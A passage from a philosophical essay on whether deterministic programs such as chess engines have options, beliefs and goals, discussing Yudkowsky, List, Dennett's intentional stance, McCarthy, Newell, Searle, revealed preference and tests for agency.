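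Knecht answered that this still divides the states into those that can be labeled and those that can't, so the rule relies on a more basic idea of possibility. Another reader, Nick Tarleton, replied that there are only states the algorithm labels and states it doesn't. Tarleton seems to be right, because on the small board, saying that the planner can label c1 adds nothing to saying that it does so in the third step. In the same thread, Knecht accepted that one could explain whole numbers by matching pebbles to sheep without mentioning numbers. The rule for fizzbin is the same kind of explanation.

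The reply shows that a planner can work without any idea of possibility, but it doesn't yet show that "fizzbin" has much to do with "could". The two are connected because a "fizzbin" label can be wrong. As Cyan pointed out, people sometimes injure themselves because they regard a physically impossible state as reachable. Similarly, if a bug made the planner label the centre square, its plan would fail when someone tried it on the board. A label is correct when it matches what would happen if the planner sent out the action, which is also what McCarthy's cut wire tests.

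The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different difficulty. If options are the possibilities an algorithm goes through, a slow algorithm would seem to have more of them than a fast one, because any reasonably clever algorithm leaves many possibilities unexamined. With alpha-beta pruning, for instance, the three-move program never scores Black's second reply to C. Aaronson suggested defining options by the whole space of states, regardless of how the algorithm searches it. But it seems better to keep both notions, using the space of states for what the knight or the program can do and the list for what the program has to choose from. A program that overlooks a legal move has fewer options to compare, as the International Master did.

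### "If I wanted" and "if 1 = 2"

Yudkowsky recommended saying "I could reach X by doing Y, if I wanted" rather than "I could". Knecht asked how this differs from "I could reach X by doing Y, if 1 = 2", since under determinism he couldn't have wanted anything else, and so both conditions are impossible. Tarleton replied that we can coherently imagine someone just like Knecht who wants something different, but we can't coherently imagine that 1 equals 2. Yudkowsky conceded that the only difference is that we see at once that 1 isn't 2, but don't know which of our decisions is the determined one until we have made it.

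The problem is real for a program that reasons about its own code. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a program whose code returns X when given certain observations. A world in which the same code returns Y given the same observations is logically incoherent, because the code and the observations together determine the output.

A simple chess program avoids this problem because its model contains a board and pieces but no chess program. To score move A, it makes the move on a copy of the board and works out what follows. It never has to assume that its own code will output A.

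A reader called poke compared Yudkowsky's possibilities to a mistake about planets. Someone who knows no celestial mechanics might say that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit. After learning some, he might insist that Mars could still be anywhere if it wanted to, which means only that Mars would be somewhere else if it were different.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on "if it wanted" alone. It doesn't work so well against the list of moves. Once we understand the orbit, nothing is left of the idea that Mars could be elsewhere, whereas someone who has read the whole chess program will still find A in its memory with a −5 beside it. The unplayed moves also affect the result. Black never gets to make the reply worth −5 in the actual game, yet that reply is what keeps White from playing A. The places where Mars isn't do nothing to settle where Mars goes. (Physicists can calculate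 an orbit by comparing possible paths, but the comparison takes place in their calculation and not in Mars.)

### Rules and predictions

In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher contrasted machines that follow situation-action rules with machines that assign values to predicted outcomes. A situation-action rule links a situation directly to a response, as in "if there is fruit on the right, go right". The other kind of machine predicts what each action would lead to and takes the action whose predicted outcome has the highest value.

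In his talk "Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation", Drescher (2009) described a simulated creature with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The simulation is a computer program, so its starting conditions determine everything that happens in it. The creature works out that it would get the fruit if it went one way and fall if it went the other, and it goes towards the fruit. Drescher called this process a choice and, like Yudkowsky, compared it to adding numbers, which a computer really does even though the sum was already determined.

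The creature predicts that it would fall if it went over the cliff, so it never does. A creature that made no predictions because it believed nothing could change what was going to happen would get less fruit and fall more often.

A creature with the situation-action rule would also get the fruit. But if someone dug a pit in front of the fruit, the creature would walk into it, unless its designer had thought of pits and added a rule. The predicting creature could avoid the pit without a new rule if it could foresee the fall.

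### Must the alternatives be physically open?

One reader insisted that a real choice requires alternatives that physics leaves open. Yudkowsky replied that it doesn't, because "could" has a different sense in "I could have chosen differently". Years later, another commenter objected that this was a matter of definitions, not fact.

Suppose a deterministic chess program compares moves A and B and plays B because A would lose a rook to a competent opponent. An engineer then connects the program to a Geiger counter and a radioactive source, so that half the time it plays A instead. Both moves are now physically open, but the program loses a rook half the time against a competent opponent, and its comparison of the moves has less influence on what it plays. It would be odd to say that this program chooses and the original doesn't.

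One commenter on McAllester's reply imagined a program that picks at random only among moves tied for the top score. The randomness does no harm, but it only decides between moves that the program has already ranked as equal. Some philosophers hold that an undetermined event can be a free decision if it occurs in the right way. As List notes, they need a further argument to show that indeterminism adds anything more than randomness.

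Denying that alternatives must be physically open also creates a problem. If the program had played A, either its past would have been different or it would have broken a law of nature. *No Easy Compatibilism* reports that those who reconcile determinism with the ability to do otherwise usually accept one of these consequences, which many philosophers are unwilling to do.

Drescher thinks he has as much choice about a certain property of the distant past as about whether to raise his right hand. The universe has this property at a given moment if its state then, together with the laws of physics, implies that his right hand will be up a billion years later. If he raises his hand now, the universe had that property a billion years ago, though he hasn't changed or affected the past. The corresponding claim about a chess program is less strange. If it had played move A, its scores or its rule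 for comparing them would have been different, and an engineer who saw it play A would check these first.

### Possibility at different levels

List agrees with the sceptic that free will requires alternatives that are really possible, not merely things the agent would do under other conditions. But he denies that fundamental physics determines what is possible for an agent.

Imagine a box containing a row of three digits, each 0 or 1. At every tick the box drops the digit on the left, moves the others along and adds a 0 on the right. A window shows only the digit on the left. Two such boxes might run like this:

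| Tick | First box | Window | Second box | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 010 | 0 | 011 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 110 | 1 |
| 3 | 000 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

Anyone who knows all three digits can predict everything that will happen. But the two windows show the same thing for two ticks and then differ, so for someone who describes the box only by its window, the history "0, then 1" can continue in two ways.

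List states this in general terms. Let S be the set of detailed states and Ω the set of possible histories, where a history h gives a state for each time. The system is deterministic if any two histories in Ω that agree up to some time t agree for ever after:

if h_t = h′_t, then h = h′

Let a function σ turn each detailed state into a coarser one, where several detailed states may give the same coarse state. In the example, σ keeps the digit in the window and ignores the other two. Applying σ at every moment turns each detailed history into a coarse one. The detailed histories may all satisfy the condition even when the coarse ones don't. List calls an action possible for an agent at time t if the agent performs it in some coarse history that matches the actual one up to t.

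List appeals to the sciences of human behaviour to explain why a coarse description should count. Economists and psychologists explain what people do by supposing that people choose among several options. List holds that the best theory of any domain is our best guide to what exists in it. We believe in electrons because physicists need them to explain what they observe, and on his view we should believe in people's options for the same reason.

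He finds support in the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "can", in which the word always means "can, in view of" something. A traveller in London can fly to Paris in view of the available transport, but not in view of his bank balance. A judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise doesn't mean in view of every physical fact that led to the crime. Similarly, the chess program could have played move A in view of the rules of chess, but not in view of its code.

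In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) extends the argument to machines. A computer's detailed state may allow only one continuation while its coarse state allows several. He argues that if the best explanation of a system treats it as an agent choosing between alternatives, the deterministic processes underneath are irrelevant.

### Options or ignorance?

The box has two possible continuations at the level of its window, but it has no options. It doesn't represent or compare anything, and we see a branching history only because we can't see the other two digits. Branching at a coarse level is therefore not enough for a system to have options. List would agree, since he also requires good reason to regard the system as an agent.

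The three-move program is a harder case for List. A description of it as an agent would naturally include its preferences, meaning its scores and its rule for comparing worst cases. Those preferences already determine that it will play B, even if the description leaves out the transistors. List accepts that determinism at the psychological level would threaten free will. He thinks people escape it because their beliefs and preferences make an action likely without ruling out the others, as when someone gives in to temptation against his better judgement, which the chess program never does. To make the program's coarse history branch, we would have to leave out its scores and describe only the position and the legal moves, which is very close to what Hopefully Anonymous called a blank section of the map.

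Critics have also attacked the account as it applies to people. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) offers a probabilistic model meant to show, from List's own assumptions, that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the level of the agent. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an example about an atomic slit to argue that physical facts bear on what an agent can do. In *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, Peck argues that List is still committed to the hypothetical kind of possibility he wanted to avoid. Knowles defends the general idea that different contexts call for different kinds of possibility in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, but has doubts about List's version.

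Still, a description can leave out something the speaker knows. A programmer who has worked out that the program will play B can still say truly that the position allows A. *Solution to the free will homework problem* uses "could" differently. It presents a local discussion group's algorithm for deciding whether something could have happened, which searches for a history that ends in that event and is consistent with everything one knows except that the event didn't happen. By this test, one could have eaten a different breakfast, but only because people don't know exactly how they make decisions. Someone who had read the chess program's code would have to conclude that it couldn't have played A.

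Yudkowsky warned against confusing these two senses. "I could have a heart attack at any time" expresses uncertainty, while "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to" claims an ability. A spectator who says before the move that the program could play A may mean only that he doesn't know what it will play, and he'll have to withdraw the claim when it plays B. The program's own list of moves doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. Someone who knew every bit in the machine's memory would still find three moves on the list, even though he would know which one the program was going to play.

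## Predicting a machine by assuming it will choose well

Someone playing against a chess program usually can't read its list of moves and has to guess from the board what it will do. Players guess fairly well, mostly by asking what a good player would do. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked when this method works and compared it with two other ways of predicting a machine, calling all three "stances".

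From the physical stance, one predicts the machine by applying the laws of nature to its physical state, tracing the effects of each input through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would take enormous and pointless labour. People take the physical stance towards computers mainly when something is wrong, as when they predict that an unplugged machine won't answer.

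Someone who takes the design stance assumes that each part does its job. With the program's listing, they can work out its move by following the instructions, without knowing what the circuits are made of. People also take this stance when they expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin.

Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a machine ascribes goals and information to it and assumes that it will do whatever is most rational given both. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the program listing, so he concluded that an opponent's best hope was to work out the best move and expect the machine to play it.

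In the three-move example, all three stances lead to the prediction that the machine will play B. A physicist would need the state of every transistor, and a programmer would need the six scores and the rule for comparing worst cases. An opponent needs only the board and a fair knowledge of chess. He sees that, against a good reply, A loses a rook and C gains nothing, so he expects B.

The stances differ in which faults they miss. Suppose a transistor fails and the machine prints A, although its search picked B. The programmer and the opponent are both wrong, and only the physicist could have foreseen the move. Now suppose the hardware works but a typing mistake in the evaluation function turns the −5 into +5. The lowest value for A is now +3, so the program plays A. A programmer who follows the listing with its mistake will predict this, but the opponent won't. The physicist could predict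 both faults in principle, but not in time for the next move.

The opponent can also mispredict a machine that has no fault. The rational move depends on what the machine knows, and Dennett noted that this might include the opponent's own failings, such as an inability to see four moves ahead. If the program knew that Black always overlooked the reply worth −5, A would be its best move. There may also be several equally good moves, or the opponent may not be strong enough to find the best one. An amateur playing a modern chess engine can be almost certain that he will lose but unable to predict most of its moves.

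### Foreseeing a recapture

Some moves are easy to predict even against a much stronger player. Suppose a chess program is playing White. Black's queen takes White's queen, and a White rook can take back. If White does anything else, it will be nine points down by Shannon's weights, so Black expects the rook to take. Black can predict this without having seen the program play before, even if the position has never occurred in any game.

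Black might be predicting that the rook will take only because players who lose a queen usually take back if they can. We can test this by changing the position so that the rook is also guarding White's back row, and Black will give checkmate there if the rook leaves. Someone relying on the habit would still predict that the rook will take, but someone asking what would be best for White would predict that it will stay.

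Dennett made the same point with animals, against Skinner's hope of predicting behaviour from a history of rewards. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without knowing anything about its training. In another example, someone trains a mouse to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose, then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a series of movements, it would jab its nose into empty air after the fourth step. Dennett expected, as most people would, that it would take a fifth step, but he cited no experiment.

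The prediction has to be based on what the system takes to be true, even when that is false. Dennett imagined a man trained to press the button under the longer of two pictures. If the man sees an optical illusion, he will press the button under the picture that looks longer. Likewise, an opponent who knows that a program overvalues its bishops should expect it to refuse some good trades.

### What the prediction leaves unexplained

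Dennett would bet that if someone asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. The bet could fail, so it has some content. But we can't learn from it how mathematicians multiply, and he would make the same bet about Martians who could talk to us. He concluded that the success of such predictions neither supports nor undermines any particular account of a system's design.

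Black's prediction about the recapture is similar. It would have come true whether the opponent was Shannon's program, a person, or a machine with a special rule for taking back queens. Black knows which move to expect and can say why it is good, but doesn't know how the machine comes to make a good move.

Later in the same paper, Dennett conceded, as he would again in his reply to Skinner, that a theory of this kind is empty as psychology because it "presupposes and does not explain rationality or intelligence". Anyone who calls an event in the brain a message takes out what he called a loan of intelligence, since a message needs something that understands it. A theorist repays the loan by replacing the reader of the message with parts that need less understanding, and eventually none. He thought researchers in artificial intelligence already worked this way, starting with a problem such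 as how to get a computer to make the right decisions and ending with a design. In a chess program, routines like Shannon's repay the loan we take out when we say that the program considers its moves.

Dennett didn't think game theory was empty in this way, because it describes what rational players would do and isn't meant to explain how anyone comes to be rational.

### The queen that comes out early

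In "A Cure for the Common Code?", another essay in *Brainstorms*, Dennett recalled a chess programmer's complaint that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The program represented many things explicitly, but nothing like "get the queen out early" was among them. Dennett used the example to argue against the view that believing something requires having a sentence with that content stored in the head. Stich (2011) reports in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* that Dennett held that the beliefs we ascribe to a system need not be represented inside it.

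Dennett didn't say where the program's habit came from, but Shannon's formula shows how one like it could arise. Suppose each side has moved its king's pawn two squares, and a program scores the position immediately after its own move. White and Black have 29 legal moves each. If White's queen goes to the edge of the board (h5), White has 39 moves and Black has 26. At 0.1 for each extra move, the position scores +1.3. If White brings out the king's knight (to f3) instead, the knight blocks the queen and a pawn, leaving White with 27 moves against Black's 29, for a score of −0.2. This program would prefer the queen's move because of its rule about mobility, which contains nothing specific about bringing out queens.

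"It thinks it should get its queen out early" is quite a good prediction of how a chess program will play. The evidence for it comes from earlier games, and it would be wrong if the queen stayed on its starting square. An opponent can use it by keeping some pieces ready to attack the queen. It also explains some of what happens in a game, such as why the program kept losing time by moving its queen to safety.

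The remark doesn't explain why the program brings its queen out. Explaining that would require finding the mobility term, which would also improve the predictions. A programmer who knows about the term can say that the habit would weaken if the term's weight were zero, and that the program has no such reason to bring the queen out when it would have fewer moves in the open than at home. The programmer who made the complaint couldn't have guessed either of these things from the remark alone.

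The remark about the queen therefore differs from "the program chose B because its worst outcome was best". Both attribute something mental to a program, and either could help an opponent, but only the sentence about B also describes a step in the computation.

### Beliefs for a thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful if it helps us understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or how to repair or improve it. Ascribing beliefs is most useful when we don't know how the machine works, although it is easiest when we already do.

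McCarthy's simplest case was a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't understand the idea of "too cold", since that phrase belongs to our language.

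McCarthy agreed that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat. But he later argued (McCarthy 1983) that leaving out the easy cases would be like starting the numbers at two because nobody needs numbers to count nothing or a single thing.

To make the idea more exact, McCarthy wrote B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For a thermostat, one can simply list which belief goes with which state. He thought no formula could do this for all machines, so he gave criteria for judging any proposed B:

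- The beliefs should include some of their own obvious consequences, and should be as consistent as possible.
- They should change in a reasonable way as new observations come in.
- The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If two ascriptions account for the behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better.

The last criterion rules out ascribing beliefs to stones, since they do nothing that a belief would help explain. McCarthy compared the whole procedure to solving a cryptogram. Nobody can prove that a solution is unique, but people almost never find two different solutions that both make sense unless the message is very short.

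A thermostat's states can be interpreted in more than one way. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a detailed summary of Dennett's later work, Dennett pointed out that the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently. The state that meant "too cold" could then just as well mean "too slow". The more ways a machine has of sensing the world and acting on it, the harder it is to reinterpret its states this way.

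When the upstairs of his house got too hot, McCarthy found it useful to ascribe beliefs to the thermostats, because this gave him a list of places to look for the fault. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. The actual cause was a stuck valve, which kept the hot water running after a controller tried to shut it off.

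He also asked why anyone should ascribe beliefs to a program after reading its complete listing. One practical reason was that people usually can't observe the state of a running program. Another was that a programmer can often find a bug by asking which false belief would account for it. Simulating the program and its surroundings might also be a billion times too slow. McCarthy noted that all his reasons come from limits on what people can find out and work out.

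Even someone who knew the laws of physics perfectly might face such limits. McCarthy imagined robots living in the Game of Life, a grid where a simple rule turns each cell on or off depending on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The robots are patterns of cells, and they know the rule and the starting state of their world. But their simulations run more slowly than the world does, so they never catch up with the present. No shortcut could work for every pattern either, since a robot could use it to predict its own future and then do something else. McCarthy claimed, without proof, that a successful robot would have to predict the others by ascribing beliefs and purposes to them.

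### Newell's knowledge level

McCarthy justified ascribing beliefs to machines by what people need. Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, thought such descriptions also capture something about the machine. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, such as electronic circuits, logic gates and programs. In *The Knowledge Level*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Newell (1980) proposed one more level immediately above the program. At this level, a system has goals, possible actions and knowledge, and its behaviour follows a single law, the principle of rationality. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

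Suppose the three-move program's goal is to be at least a point ahead whatever Black replies. It knows that B leads to this, so by the principle it selects B. If its only goal is to avoid losing a rook, both B and C achieve it, and the principle doesn't determine which it plays. Newell accepted that descriptions at this level are often incomplete, but he held that the level is as much a part of the machine as its circuits, and not only an observer's point of view.

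The principle is also too strong to be true of real machines. The rules of chess and the position on the board determine which moves are best, so a program that worked out everything that follows from them would play perfectly. The philosopher Karl Popper called his own version of the principle nearly empty and strictly speaking false, but tremendously useful.

Like Dennett's stance, the principle leaves a gap as an explanation, because no part of the program uses it. The program picks a move by running routines that list, score and compare moves, and when those routines are poor, its move doesn't fit the principle. An observer can still use the principle to predict the move, much as someone can predict a calculator's answers from the rules of arithmetic.

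### Not rational enough

The philosopher Stephen Stich made a more general objection, based on human irrationality, in the essay that reports Dennett's view of stored beliefs. He argued that if an intentional system believes and wants exactly what it should, then people aren't intentional systems, because they make mistakes in arithmetic and want things that are bad for them. Stich found two replies in Dennett's work, which he called the hard line and the soft line.

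On the hard line, we should keep the ideal of perfect rationality, and when someone falls too far short of it, we should stop ascribing beliefs and predict the person from the design stance. Stich answered with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. He still ascribes beliefs and desires to the boy, but not perfect rationality.

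Dennett sometimes defended the hard line by arguing that natural selection favours creatures whose beliefs are mostly true. Stich replied that it favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that got sick after a meal may do well to treat all similar food as poison, even if nearly all of it is safe.

The soft line starts from perfect rationality and subtracts particular weaknesses until the description fits. Dennett doubted this approach, comparing it to adding a rule to chess that a game with up to some fixed number of illegal moves is still legal, which confuses the rules with what people get away with. In a later paper he accepted that people correct their predictions using what they have learned about one another's failings, but insisted that these predictions still rest on an ideal of rationality. Stich preferred the soft line but wanted to drop the ideal. He thought we compare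 others with ourselves, so only unfamiliar mistakes puzzle us.

Chess players often predict mistakes. Stich quotes Dennett's own example of a spectator who says that a player will forget about a knight once his opponent moves the queen. Someone who knows that a program never looks more than two moves ahead can also set a trap that closes on the third, and expect the program to fall into it. Stich's objection therefore only slightly weakens the stance as a way of predicting, as long as the user is prepared to adjust it.

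The blunder weakens the stance more as a way of explaining the program than as a way of predicting it. The program's design limits it to looking two moves ahead, and that limit explains the blunder far better than assuming the program will choose well. Dennett said in 1971 that as we discover more of a system's imperfections, we end up predicting it from its design.

### In the machine or in the observer?

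In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the Berkeley philosopher John Searle quoted and rejected McCarthy's claim that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thought that a theory which ascribes beliefs to a piece of metal on the wall, in the same sense as to people, has lost the distinction that a theory of mind is supposed to explain. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he contrasted a man whose thirst is real whatever anyone says about him with an unwatered lawn that is thirsty only as a way of talking. For Searle, a chess program's preference for B is also only a way of talking.

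The 1971 paper contains a short reply. Dennett defined intentional systems as those we can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, without claiming that they really have any. Someone who dislikes the word "belief" can say "belief-analogue" and make the same predictions. Dennett concedes a good deal here, because Searle can still say that real beliefs are something else.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* reports that Dennett later took the stronger position that being reliably predictable in this way is enough for having beliefs. In "True Believers", he imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone, and so never think of them as having beliefs. A Martian and a human listen to a woman on the telephone with her husband. She repeats that he will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to buy some wine. The human predicts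 that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian has to calculate the movements of an astronomical number of particles to make the same prediction, and can't imagine how the human did it without those calculations. Dennett thought the Martian had missed something that was really there.

"Real Patterns" (1991) explains what Dennett thought the Martian had missed. It shows several pictures made of black and white dots. Each is a row of alternating black and white blocks, like a simple bar code, with a different amount of random noise added. Listing every dot describes such a picture completely. If only a few dots are wrong, it is shorter to say "a bar code, except for these dots". With enough noise, the list of exceptions is as long as the list of dots, and no pattern is left. Dennett held that a pattern is real if some description of the data is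 shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

He then imagined a pattern of cells in the Game of Life that plays chess. Someone who knew which cells stood for the moves could predict the state of many cells by thinking about chess instead of applying the rule to each cell. The predictions would sometimes be wrong, but they would take a tiny fraction of the work.

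The same applies to the three-move program. For one position, "it plays the move with the best worst outcome" is no shorter than "it plays B". For a thousand positions, a record of the program's moves needs a thousand entries, while the rule stays the same length and also covers positions that aren't in the record. Observers who invented a new goal after every move would never be wrong, but their descriptions would be no shorter than the record.

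This answers part of Searle's objection. An observer has to look for the pattern, but looking doesn't make the predictions come true. Dennett accepted that two observers might describe the same behaviour by different patterns, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no fact about which was right. His argument doesn't show that a program wants to win the way a thirsty man wants water. If Searle's distinction is about what it is like to want something, a short description of the program's moves has no bearing on it. Someone who accepts the distinction can still use the stance to predict chess moves.

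### Why does it work?

People can predict something without understanding it. In *Dennett's "The intentional stance"*, his notes on one of Dennett's later books, McCarthy (1990) pointed out that someone could predict the paths of the planets as accurately and for as long as they liked without knowing that energy and momentum are conserved.

According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Dennett thought it beyond doubt that people's behaviour follows a real pattern that we describe with beliefs and desires. He thought one could accept this and still doubt that a similar pattern inside the brain produces the behaviour. The chess program that brought its queen out early, for example, had a pattern in its play but no matching pattern in its code.

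We therefore need to explain why the stance works. One explanation is historical. Evolution has made animals fairly good at getting what they need, and programmers keep the chess programs that play well. Another explanation describes how the machinery produces good moves. From the historical explanation, we can expect good play in conditions like those in which programmers selected the program, but we can't infer much about very different conditions.

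A commenter on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* raised this problem when discussing arguments about the dangers of AI, which depend on what a system will do in circumstances nobody has observed. The commenter asked why predictions from the intentional stance should keep working in those circumstances if being an agent only means being predictable from that stance. Another commenter replied that we can require that a description in terms of beliefs and goals predict behavior in new situations as well as old ones, but granted that we would need further assumptions about how the system works before expecting a description to pass that test.

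McCarthy compared predicting a system from its beliefs and goals to using a flip-flop, a small circuit that stores one bit. The manufacturer's data sheet describes what the flip-flop will do if the voltages are right and the inputs change only at certain times. Outside these conditions, the manufacturer doesn't promise that two flip-flops will behave alike or even survive. McCarthy suggested that beliefs and goals also let us predict a system only while its inputs are of the proper kind.

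The manufacturer can write the sheet because its engineers know how the circuit works, but an opponent who knows a chess program only from its games has no such sheet. Suppose he has watched it play a thousand games against people who never set a trap more than two moves deep, and his prediction that it will find a good move has been right almost every time. Then a stronger player sets a trap three moves deep. He can't tell from the thousand games whether the program will detect it, but a programmer who has read how far ahead the program searches can.

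## Tests for whether a goal says more than the record of behaviour

An opponent who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can be proved wrong by its next move, but not if he waits to see the move and then picks a goal that fits it. In the comments on *Possibility and Could-ness*, a reader called Caledonian objected that Yudkowsky was being arbitrary in calling a process a choice, since one could just as easily say that it wasn't. The same objection applies to saying that a program has a goal, unless the goal rules out some behaviour.

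### A goal for every behaviour

Suppose a system gives the output π(x) whenever it receives the input x. Define a utility function, meaning a rule that scores outputs, like this:

u(x, y) = 1 if y = π(x), and 0 otherwise

For every input, the system's actual output scores 1, the highest possible score, so the system always maximises u. The proof uses only the system's behaviour, so it works for every system. If the system behaves randomly, we can wait until it has finished, then give 1 to the history that happened and 0 to all the others.

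A stone rolling down a hill maximises the utility function that gives 1 to the path it takes and 0 to every other path. The three-move program maximises the function that gives 1 to B and 0 to A and C. If a transistor fails and the program prints A, it maximises the function that gives 1 to A and 0 to B and C. None of these functions depends on the scores in the table, such as the −5.

An even simpler function, a reward of zero for everything, is consistent with any behaviour because it makes every output as good as every other. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* and credit it to early work on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a system's goal from its behaviour.

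The proof shows that "it maximises some utility function" is an empty claim, but not every claim about a goal is empty. For example, "it tries not to lose material within two moves" is false of a program that keeps leaving its queen where a pawn can take it. To make a claim that isn't empty, one has to limit the possible goals, for instance by requiring the same goal in many situations or by treating a complicated goal as less likely than a simple one.

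### Purpose as feedback

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, was an early attempt to set such a limit. They wanted to define purpose by what an observer can see. To them, behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the system reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. They thought that purposeful behaviour generally needs negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the system's course. A homing torpedo, for example, steers left when its target is to the left. A clock has no purpose in this sense, because its movement is not directed towards a final condition.

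The American philosopher Richard Taylor replied in "Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness" (1950) that the definition covers almost anything. Nearly every object ends up in some definite relation to another, as a stone does when it rolls down a hill and stops against a wall. Taylor also pointed out that people pursue things that don't exist. A chess player may spend half an hour looking for a forced checkmate that isn't there, so no signal from it can correct his search.

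Taylor's first objection works better against the final condition than against the feedback. If someone knocks the stone sideways, it stops somewhere else, whereas the torpedo turns back towards the ship. But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push. One could answer that the torpedo, unlike the marble, has one part that detects the error and another that corrects it. That may be right, but it requires looking inside the torpedo, and the definition was supposed to rely on what an observer can see from outside.

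In "Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior" (1950), Rosenblueth and Wiener defended their approach by imagining a car that follows a man down a road in order to run him over. They thought that replacing the driver with sensors and mechanical controls would make no scientifically important difference to the analysis. Taylor answered that purpose requires a desire, and a belief that the behaviour will help to satisfy it. Both sides could predict that the car would swerve if the man did, so by then they were arguing about what "purpose" should mean.

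### Choosing from menus

Economists made claims about preference testable by checking whether a chooser's selections from different menus are consistent. In the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, someone who picks x when y is also available reveals a preference for x over y. One such choice proves little, but several can conflict with each other. When the chooser picks exactly one item from each menu, consistency requires that the chosen item still be chosen when other items are removed.

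If the choices meet this condition, a single ranking accounts for all of them. The item chosen from the full menu ranks first, the item chosen once that one is removed ranks second, and so on. Suppose x is the highest-ranked item on some menu. When x was ranked, the chooser picked it from a menu that included everything on this one, so by the condition the chooser must pick x here too.

An engineer can run this test on a chess program by deleting moves from its list before it compares them. The table shows what four programs would play in the three-move example. The first is the original program. The second always plays the first move on its list, and the third always plays the second move. The fourth works out how far each score falls short of the best score in the same column of the original table, and plays the move whose largest shortfall is smallest. Decision theorists call this rule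 minimax regret.

| Menu | Best worst case | First on list | Second on list | Smallest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | A | B | B |
| A, B | B | A | B | B |
| B, C | B | B | C | C |
| A, C | C | A | C | C |

The original program is consistent, with the ranking B, C, A. The program that plays the second move on its list is inconsistent, because it picks B from the full menu but C when only B and C are left. Only six of the 24 possible ways to choose from these four menus fit a ranking, so the condition rules out the other 18.

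Consistency is still a poor test for choice in the working sense. The program that plays the first move on its list passes without comparing anything. The program that minimises regret compares every score in the table, but it fails because deleting A removes the +3 from the first column, and B then looks worse next to C. It also makes the same four selections as the program that plays the second move on its list, so nobody could tell the two apart by what they select from these menus.

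The economist Amartya Sen argued in "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993) that choices can't be consistent or inconsistent without some idea of what the chooser is trying to do. A polite guest may decline the last apple in a bowl but take one if there are two. This breaks the consistency condition, since the guest chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second. The choices make sense once we know that the guest doesn't want to be greedy. We could restore consistency by treating "the last apple" and "an apple with another left over" as different items. But if we may split items whenever choices conflict, no choices will ever conflict, and some utility function will fit any behaviour.

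Economists and philosophers also disagree about what a consistent ranking describes. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008) that economic models don't describe the brain, so evidence about the brain can't refute them. On this view, a preference summarises choices. Sen had argued in 1973 that revealed preference theory owes its appeal to the assumption that choices reveal something behind them. Franz Dietrich and Christian List defended a similar view in "Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics" (2016), arguing that preferences are real mental states, which economists may infer from choices and other evidence, much as physicists infer things they can't observe directly.

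The last two columns of the table support Dietrich and List's view, at least for machines. Changing the scores would change one program's selections but not the other's. If a preference only summarises choices, the two programs have the same preferences over these menus, and this difference is left out. An economist who only wants to forecast sales may not need to know which kind of process produces the choices, as long as nothing disturbs it.

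### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's question of which stance works better into a calculation. They compared two kinds of explanation for a record of behaviour. A "device" explanation links inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" explanation names a goal and assumes that the system mostly does what best achieves it. If M_d and M_g are the probabilities that the two kinds of explanation give to the record, and both start out equally likely, then by Bayes' rule

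P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

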